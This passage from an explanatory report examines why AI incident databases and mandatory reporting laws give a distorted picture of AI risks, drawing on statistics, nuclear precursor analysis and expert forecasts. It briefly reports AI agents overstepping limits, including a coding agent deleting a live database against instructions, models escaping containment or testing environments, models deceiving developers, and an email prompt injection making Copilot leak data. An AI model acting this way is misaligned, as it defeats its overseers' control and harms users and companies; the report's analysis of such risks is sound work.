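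**Statistical harms** are the hardest to trace, because there may be no individual case to find. Suppose a fair lender would reject 20% of applicants from some group, and a biased algorithm rejects 22%. Out of 10,000 applicants, 200 are denied a loan because of the bias. Possibly nobody, including the lender, can tell which 200 of the 2,200 rejected applicants a fair lender would have approved. An analyst with all 10,000 applications could still show that the harm occurred, but an applicant couldn't show it from their own rejection.

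The AI Incident Database is built around specific events, so such evidence fits it poorly. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an "issue", not an incident, if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. A study that proved the 200 unfair rejections might therefore add no incidents, even though a lawsuit by one rejected applicant could add one.

Editors have made exceptions for harms to society as a whole. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss an entry about YouTube, whose recommendation algorithm reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate could be serious. Paeth and colleagues say entries like this are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare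 with others.

Slow harms are hard to record as incidents because they have no obvious date for editors to enter or journalists to report. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Some fell into severe financial difficulty, and authorities took many children into foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm to the families ended.

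Investigators often cannot determine what the AI system contributed to a harm. Whether it caused the harm depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The operator may also not have kept adequate logs, or somebody may have destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues expect some of this information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

### Why do companies keep quiet?

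Companies usually know more than anyone else about how their systems fail, but they have good reasons not to write it down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability. Plaintiffs suing for damages have to establish a harm, and a company's own records of harm are the sort of evidence their lawyers look for. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but says this has mostly not happened.

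Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without classifying the problems as harms. These reports serve some of the same purposes as incident records and could be very useful for ranking risks, but the public rarely sees them.

Companies also add little information once an incident is public. The database's editors had tagged 163 news stories and other documents as official responses from the companies responsible. Richards and colleagues found that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, or a spokesperson's reply to a journalist. Only about five were official statements a company had volunteered.

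When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose can look more dangerous than the ones that don't. KQED reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. A ranking by number of known escapes would make those two look the most dangerous and show zero escapes for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But nobody outside those three companies knows whether they had no escapes or didn't disclose them.

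### What do the press and the editors select?

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend mainly on news coverage. Richards and colleagues explain that the press favors surprising or controversial events and may give more attention to some groups of victims than to others. Only a very small fraction of the incidents the press covers reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those come from English-language media. An algorithm that wrongly cuts off benefits in a country with little English-language press is therefore unlikely to appear in the database.

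A few volunteers and editors also have a lot of influence over what the database contains. Most submitters have sent only one report, while a handful have sent hundreds. Seven incidents in the database involve ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues say that police systems could be prominent because of who was looking, since a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

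This also weakens the link between press attention and the number of reports attached to an incident. The incidents in the study had between 1 and 58 reports each, and often one person had submitted most of them. One prolific submitter told the researchers about stopping a search when new articles add nothing interesting or time runs out.

**Press interest changes over time.** Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the database's reports by topic for a business school project, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. By 2019 attention had moved from robots to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, although self-driving cars stayed in the news. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023.

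The students attribute the fall in robot stories to a change in journalists' interests. That is plausible, since companies were still using robots in 2019, but sorting articles by topic can't show whether robots were also becoming safer.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's analysis of its own monitor, found similar shifts on a larger scale. Some of its 14 themes, which include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, took up a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking share, and others came and went. A shrinking share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents, but a ranking based on media reports will depend partly on which year it covers.

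**Editors exclude some failures on purpose.** The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor normally excludes routine downtime, poor benchmark results, and chatbot errors that nobody acted on. These rules are sensible for a database of harm, but they mean its counts can't show how often AI systems fail, only how often a failure leads to documented harm.

**Editors also merge events.** They normally record a lawsuit or an official investigation as another report on the original incident, which prevents double counting. They can also record a separate event as a "variant" of an existing incident if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. A coordinated campaign can count as one incident no matter how many fake posts it includes. The guide lets editors split cases when merging would hide something important, such as a different victim or location.

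Merging affects some risks much more than others. Car crashes are easy to separate because each has its own time and place, and Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. The Dutch benefits scandal counts as a single incident. This 41-to-1 ratio does not reflect how many people the crashes or the scandal harmed.

**Incomplete classification leaves out more incidents.** In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents, but Paeth and colleagues report that annotators had applied its main harm taxonomy to only 214 of them, and a taxonomy of technical failures to 188. A count by type using either taxonomy would have left out more than 70% of the database. Annotators also disagreed about how to label the same incident, and repeatedly revising the definitions reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. The MIT tracker avoids the gap in coverage because its language model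 labels every incident.

### How do delays and growing attention distort trends?

Recent counts are usually incomplete because many incidents take time to become public. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year, of which 60 become public in the same year, 30 a year later, and 10 the year after that. At the end of the third year, the database would contain 100 incidents from the first year, 90 from the second, and 60 from the third. Incidents would appear to have fallen by 40%, although the actual number per year had not changed.

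The delay also depends on the type of harm. A robotaxi crash can be in the news within hours, while discrimination may become public only through a lawsuit or an audit years later. Using only recent incidents keeps a ranking from relying on outdated systems, but it favors harms that become public quickly. Researchers can check how serious the problem is using a chart of the time between each incident and its first published report, which is linked from the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page.

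The date in an incident record can be later than the harm itself. If editors can't establish when a harm happened, Atherton and McGregor allow them to use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, as a last resort, of a news story. Discrimination that began in 2021 could therefore appear as an incident from 2025.

Unlike delay, growing attention raises the number of recorded incidents, because more journalists looking for AI stories will find more incidents. The number also depends on how much work goes into the database. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian attribute to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

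OECD's *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* allows for growing attention to AI by comparing incidents with all AI-related news events. It finds that reported incidents are rising but remain a stable share of those events. The increase could therefore come entirely from more coverage of AI, or wider use of AI could be producing more harm and more news at about the same rate. The stable share can't show whether AI is becoming safer per use, because the number of news events doesn't measure how much AI is used.

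The same uncertainty applies to the rapid growth in fraud incidents. Criminals are probably using AI more, but victims, banks and reporters have also become more familiar with deepfakes. As a result, a scam that would have passed for an ordinary one in 2021 is now more likely to count as an AI incident.

### What do the records count too readily?

Incident records can exaggerate some risks as well as miss others. They probably exaggerate risks from famous companies, since the press is more likely to report a mistake by Google than the same mistake by an unknown firm. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of incidents involved an AI system developed or deployed by at least one of 16 large technology companies. These companies' systems also have billions of users, so the figure doesn't prove that the press is unfair to them.

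The AI Incident Database records allegations, so a simple count also gives an unproved claim the same weight as a court's finding, even if the entry includes the word "allegedly". In one of the most heavily covered incidents, students at a New Jersey high school allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The police recovered no images, although some students and staff reportedly saw them. The allegation may well be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a car crash that officials have investigated.

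Unproved claims are probably a smaller problem for rankings than missing events. If a fifth of the 50 scams in the earlier example were false, 40 would remain, still four times the number of recorded rejections. Removing every false claim wouldn't correct the ranking, because the error comes mainly from the 4,990 rejections missing from the database.

### How much do older reporting systems miss?

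In medicine, Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

The spread matters more than the median for rankings. An under-reporting rate of 82% means 18% of side effects get reported, while a rate of 98% means only 2% do. If two equally common side effects had these rates, one would have nine times as many reports as the other. Some of the spread probably comes from differences in the studies' methods and countries, so the gap between two side effects in the same system could be smaller.

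Aviation shows that reporting can be much more complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

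The difference between 6% and 91% probably has a lot to do with the type of event. A bird strike is sudden, often leaves physical evidence, and happens around trained people who know where to report it. A side effect can look like a symptom of the illness, so a doctor has to suspect the drug before there is anything to report. A robotaxi collision is easy to recognize, like a bird strike, but a biased hiring decision can go unnoticed, like a side effect, because the rejected applicant may put it down to bad luck.

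The purpose of a reporting system also affects what people report. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems are meant both to help people learn from failures and to punish those responsible. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. McGregor describes a similar liability problem at AI companies.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how likely an AI incident is to be reported. To make one, researchers would need an independent count of harms to compare with the database, such as a survey of scam victims or an audit of hiring decisions. Without that comparison, they have little basis for correcting the database's counts.

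### What will mandatory reporting add?

Several new laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to the government. The two American laws below apply to developers of *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, while the European rule applies to *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
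|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days | Main high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

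**The EU AI Act** has the broadest definition. It covers breaches of fundamental rights, so Article 73 could bring in cases of discrimination that the press misses, though this will take time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws to August 2, 2028. Stand-alone systems on the market before the 2027 date will generally be exempt from those obligations unless somebody substantially modifies them.

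The postponement may not formally change Article 73, which is in a later chapter of the Act than the delayed provisions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists those provisions as the first three sections of the third chapter, which include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. But Article 73's duty to report incidents in high-risk systems probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. The European Commission was also still working out the details of that duty in September 2025, when it published the draft guidance described in A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

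California's SB 53 is already in force, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers very little of what incident databases contain. A typical deepfake scam or biased hiring tool would not qualify. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition includes theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over the model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the provision on models that deceive their developers applies without any actual harm.

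*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold. The public knows about OpenAI's role because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

SB 53 has also added nothing visible to the public record so far. The portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the state must begin publishing annual anonymized reports by January 1, 2027. Without names, researchers may struggle to match these reports to incidents already in other databases.

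New York's RAISE Act will have similar limits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, signed in March, aligns some key definitions with California's. An earlier version had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. IRMI lists what a report must contain: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Reports don't have to include how much people had used the model, so researchers still couldn't calculate a rate. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

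In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing, after what it called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments. If these proposals become law, the number of recorded incidents will probably jump, and analysts will have to avoid mistaking the effect of the new rules for a rise in failures.

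Reporting duties mainly affect disclosure, so they can't do much about harms that nobody has noticed or traced to AI. In the example at the start, suppose a law forced companies to disclose every case traced to AI, and a regulator published them all, correctly labeled. The list would contain 400 scams and 100 unfair rejections, so ranking the two harms by count would still put them in the wrong order. Finding the other 4,900 unfair rejections would require auditing complete hiring records, including applications that nobody complained about.

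## What can incident data say about rare or unprecedented failures?

Incident records can set an upper limit on the probability of a failure that has never happened, but for AI catastrophes the limit is too high to be much use. Counts of rare failures are also unstable, and the average recorded loss can be far below the expected loss if the largest event hasn't happened yet. Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence, provided a disaster would have the same causes as the smaller failures.

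### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This result is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never had a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above 3%.

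A hypothetical corpus of 1,400 AI incidents contains no catastrophes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes a real corpus of similar size, with 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. For the hypothetical corpus, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/1,400, or about 0.2%, on the chance that a *recorded incident* is a catastrophe, but that isn't the quantity people need. If the corpus grows by 1,000 incidents a year, a 0.2% rate would mean two catastrophes a year.

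To estimate a yearly probability, we have to count each year as one trial. If the corpus covers ten years, n is too small for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% a year. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, is equivalent to about 5% a year. Even if the risk had been that high for the past decade, there would have been a 62% chance of seeing no catastrophe, so the lack of one is very weak evidence against the panel's estimate.

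The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays the same. Many AI incidents involve the same few models, so 1,400 incidents provide less evidence than 1,400 independent trials would. They also all involve past systems, so they include no trials of a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate would ruin a ranking. A 26% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $26 billion a year, so any disaster of that size would go to the top of the list, however far-fetched. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can cause this problem when somebody uses them in later calculations. It recommends starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what people already know, and updating it with the data. "Neutral" priors that express no knowledge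 don't solve the problem, because different ones give different estimates. After ten years without a disaster, one common choice gives an estimate of 8% a year and another gives under 5%.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for the research institute RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

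That is the best case, because one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and two would raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, since the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive.

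Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. The fleet could drive that far in about two months. A driving record can therefore be long enough to answer a question about common harms but too short to answer the same question about rare ones.

Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, so a company can reach this scale, but Waymo did so only after its cars were already carrying passengers. Few other AI systems have comparable records. A chatbot may answer far more questions than a robotaxi drives miles, but an answer counts as a trial only if someone would find out that it had led to a death.

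### How do small counts scramble a ranking?

A few events are better than none, but not by much. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists the long-run averages that are compatible with a given count:

| Events recorded | Compatible averages (95%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |

If the true average were 1.1, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing four or more events. If it were 10.2, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing four or fewer. Anything between those values could reasonably have produced a count of four. (The limit for zero events is 3.7 here, not 3, because the table divides the 5% between the two ends.)

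Suppose one risk has eight incidents and another has four. If the two were equally common, each of the 12 incidents would be equally likely to involve either risk, and a split at least as uneven as eight to four would happen 39% of the time. So there is no good reason to think the risk with eight incidents is more common. The same applies to the tracker's earlier counts of six incidents for weapons and cyberattacks and at most eight for dangerous capabilities. Fraud has 193 incidents, too many more than either for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

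MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the standard list of software weakness types, had too little data in 2025 to reliably rank all the weaknesses behind flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that the ranking used 182 flaws, compared with about 39,000 for MITRE's general ranking. The weakness in 11th place accounted for only four flaws. After rank 10, one flaw more or less could change the order, so MITRE published only the top ten.

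Researchers can publish a range of ranks for each item instead of cutting the list short. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) does this for Australian political parties. The method compares every pair of parties and identifies differences too large to be chance. If two parties out of ten are clearly ahead of a given party and three are clearly behind, it ranks between third and seventh. The method put the Greens in exactly fourth place in Greater Melbourne, but the seven smallest territories had too few respondents for the ranges to be informative.

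The method has to allow for the number of comparisons, because the MIT repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs. Even if all 24 risks were equally common, testing each pair separately at the usual 5% level could produce about 14 false differences. Incidents also cluster, as in a wave of copycat scams, so the true ranges would be wider than those for voters answering independently. Statistical ranges also don't correct for harms that never reached the database.

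### Why can one loss outweigh all the others?

If a record contains 99 losses of $1 million and one of $1 billion, the average loss is about $11 million. Without the largest loss, it is $1 million. An analyst who calculated the average just before the largest loss would have underestimated it by a factor of 11, even with a complete and accurate record.

Losses like these are *heavy-tailed*, which means the largest are rare but account for much of the total. A common model is the *power law*, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x^α. Losses over $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses over $1 million when α is 2, and a tenth as common when α is 1, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

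Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates how much of the true average comes from losses larger than any in the record so far. For n losses and an α above 1, the expected share is roughly

Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ, the gamma function, is between about 0.89 and 1 for these values. The formula gives these shares:

| α | Hidden share with 100 losses | Hidden share with 1,400 losses |
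|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 37% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 63% | 49% |

With the heaviest of these tails, 14 times as much data still leaves half the average unobserved. Some samples include a gigantic loss and give an average that is too high, but most give one that is too low. In Taleb's simulation with an α of 1.25 and 1,000 losses, the sample average was below the true average about 80% of the time.

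Nuclear power is a real example. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) examined 174 accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage. Adding that one accident multiplied the average by about 2.5. The study estimates an α of about 0.55 for accidents after the late 1970s. Below 1, the model has no finite average at all, so the sample average would keep climbing as the record grew. (Real damage has some limit, if only because the world is finite.)

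Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed is less certain. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) cites evidence of heavy tails in losses from data breaches and ransomware, which closely resemble some AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses seem to be growing. It warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers and users do little to control extreme risks. In that case, a ranking based on incident rates would show agents getting safer even though their expected harm was rising.

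Weighting incidents by severity helps only if the data include some severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied this weighting to incidents involving self-driving and navigation systems from 2014 to 2025. Reviewers had rated 96% of them negligible or minor and only three "substantial", including one involving the navigation app Waze during a 2017 wildfire. The number of incidents had leveled off, while the severity-weighted total showed a weak upward trend that could easily be due to chance. With so few serious cases, rating one of them differently could change the result.

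### How does the nuclear industry use near misses?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can learn about meltdowns before they happen by studying *precursors*, which are events that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if other things had also gone wrong. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

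NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes the procedure. Plants report abnormal events, and NRC staff discard the ones that clearly had little to do with a meltdown. For the rest, they use a model of the plant to calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. If a plant loses its outside power supply, for instance, they consider how likely the backup generators and emergency pumps were to fail too. If they find a broken generator that wasn't needed, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was out of service.

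An event generally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least 1 in a million. It is "important" if the probability is at least 1 in 10,000, and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how selective this screening is. Of 165 reports in 2024, the staff screened out 141 and analyzed 24. They identified ten precursors, including one that had no report of its own. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and pumps started. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

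The program found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was almost 70 times the average for the other 72. A plain count would have weighted all 74 equally.

Without data on precursors, the NRC would have to estimate meltdown risk from the absence of meltdowns. If 100 reactors run for ten years without one, the rule of three only rules out rates above 3 in 1,000 per reactor per year. That limit would be the same even if the plants had had a series of near misses.

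The weak point is the model, which depends partly on event trees that experts fill in. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared nuclear safety models with actual losses and found that the models underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. An error that large would make the precursor probabilities useless as forecasts. The ranking of precursors could still be right if the error were similar for all of them, but a model that omits one type of disaster will rank that disaster's precursors too low.

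### What would count as a precursor for AI?

By analogy, an AI precursor would be an event in which some safeguards failed and the remaining ones prevented a disaster. Here is an invented example for a bank that uses AI agents:

| Near miss | Times a year | Chance the remaining safeguards fail | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to pay a fake invoice, and a spending limit stops it | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
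| An agent starts deleting the bank's backups, and an employee happens to notice | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |

The deleted backups are a hundredth as common but contribute five times as much to the expected number of disasters. Calculating this requires the third column, which can be filled in only by knowing what kept the event from becoming a disaster.

The Agent Incident Registry is a natural place to look for such events, since most of its records involved no actual harm. Kumar and colleagues sort them by how each event became public:

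| Type of event | Records | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt outside a test | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Flaw disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |

Only the 18 harmless attacks and five harmless failures resemble the NRC's precursors, in which a working system got into trouble during normal use. The other 280 harmless records mostly describe researchers showing that something could happen. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, leak data even if the user never clicked on anything in it. That is a valuable warning, but it doesn't show how often criminals would try the trick or how often another safeguard would stop them.

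The registry has so few near misses partly because successful safeguards rarely make news. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. If a permission check had blocked the deletion, the public would probably never have heard of it. Even in the registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether safeguards worked, so the NRC's calculation would be impossible for most of the recorded events.

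Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't be used to estimate failure rates or the risk of deploying an agent. The numbers also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved harm, but the figure rises to 31% without the records from one prolific research site.

They instead use the registry to find gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, always hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands on their own. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still fail in that way. Aviation uses near misses similarly. NASA collects voluntary reports from people in the industry and warns that these reports can't show how often a problem occurs, but a single report can reveal that it exists.

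Regulators could collect better data on AI precursors than the public can. California's SB 53 already covers some cases of models deceiving their developers. To support a score like the NRC's, the reports would also have to describe which safeguards failed, which held, and what would have happened without them.

### When do small failures not predict large ones?

Small events can help estimate the risk of large ones only if both come from the same process. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* makes this assumption explicitly. Because there are too few cyber catastrophes to estimate their tail, the study adds many smaller insurance claims, the "kittens", and treats both as draws from one power law. A power law that fits the combined data makes the assumption more plausible, but the fit depends mostly on the small claims, so it can't show whether the largest catastrophes follow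 a different pattern.

The largest nuclear accidents may not follow the same pattern as the rest. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tested them against the trend set by smaller accidents and concluded that they were too large to fit it. It proposes that an accident can run out of control once its release of radiation passes some threshold. That explanation is tentative because there are only a handful of extreme accidents to test.

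Other evidence suggests that small and large nuclear accidents can change independently. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* found that, after Three Mile Island, the median damage from an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, while the tail of the damage distribution became much heavier. A regulator who judged safety by typical accidents would have seen the improvement and missed the heavier tail.

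The difference in causes is probably greater for AI. Hundreds of deepfake investment scams show how criminals deceive people, and researchers could reasonably use them to estimate the chance of a much larger scam. They are little help in estimating the chance that somebody will use AI to build a biological weapon, which requires different skills, materials and motives. Incidents in which an agent deletes a database by mistake are perhaps in between, since the same carelessness with permissions could cause a much worse accident at a power company.

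Even when every failure costs the same, incident data can mislead if many failures could happen at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and a failure costs a company $1 million. If each company has an independent 1% chance of failure per year, a typical year will bring about ten failures and $10 million in losses. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of receiving a faulty update that makes them all fail together. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $1 billion about once a century. Ten years of records would contain about 100 incidents if the failures were independent, but would have about a 90% chance of containing none if the failures were shared.

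## How well do experts estimate rare, severe failures?

Incident records can't supply a probability for a disaster that has never happened, so someone has to estimate it. Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. Much of the difference comes from how "catastrophe" is defined, but a large disagreement remains, and forecasters' scores on short-term questions haven't resolved it. Splitting a disaster into steps makes an estimate easier to check, but it can also make the risk look far too small.

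### What did the forecasting tournament find?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other threats, as well as *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

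| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The specialists' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. The participants had four months to debate the question and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's view.

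Ranking risks by their chance of causing extinction rather than catastrophe can reverse the order. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). The two rankings are consistent because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive.

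### Why does subtracting the estimates mislead?

The Delphi panel of late 2025 gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues mention tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same year, but warn that their more lenient definition makes the comparison difficult. The panel's threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would meet the panel's definition but not the tournament's. Someone could consistently believe both 21.5% and 0.35%, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree.

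The two studies also summarize answers differently, because the panel's figure is a mean and the tournament's are medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean without changing the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

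A better comparison is between the same people's estimates for disasters of different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The estimate for the smaller disaster was therefore at least 12 times the estimate for the larger one.

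The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance of ever happening, slightly higher than the experts did. Both groups estimated that, if it does happen, there is about a one in four chance it will happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by that date. This is surprisingly close to the Delphi panel's figures, but the panel still looks more pessimistic because it was estimating events with far more deaths and gave similar probabilities to each of many risks.

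Combining the Delphi panel's estimates into one overall probability would be misleading. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues reject that reading because they didn't ask for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. One disaster could also be counted under several risks.

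### What have the scores shown so far?

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
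| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
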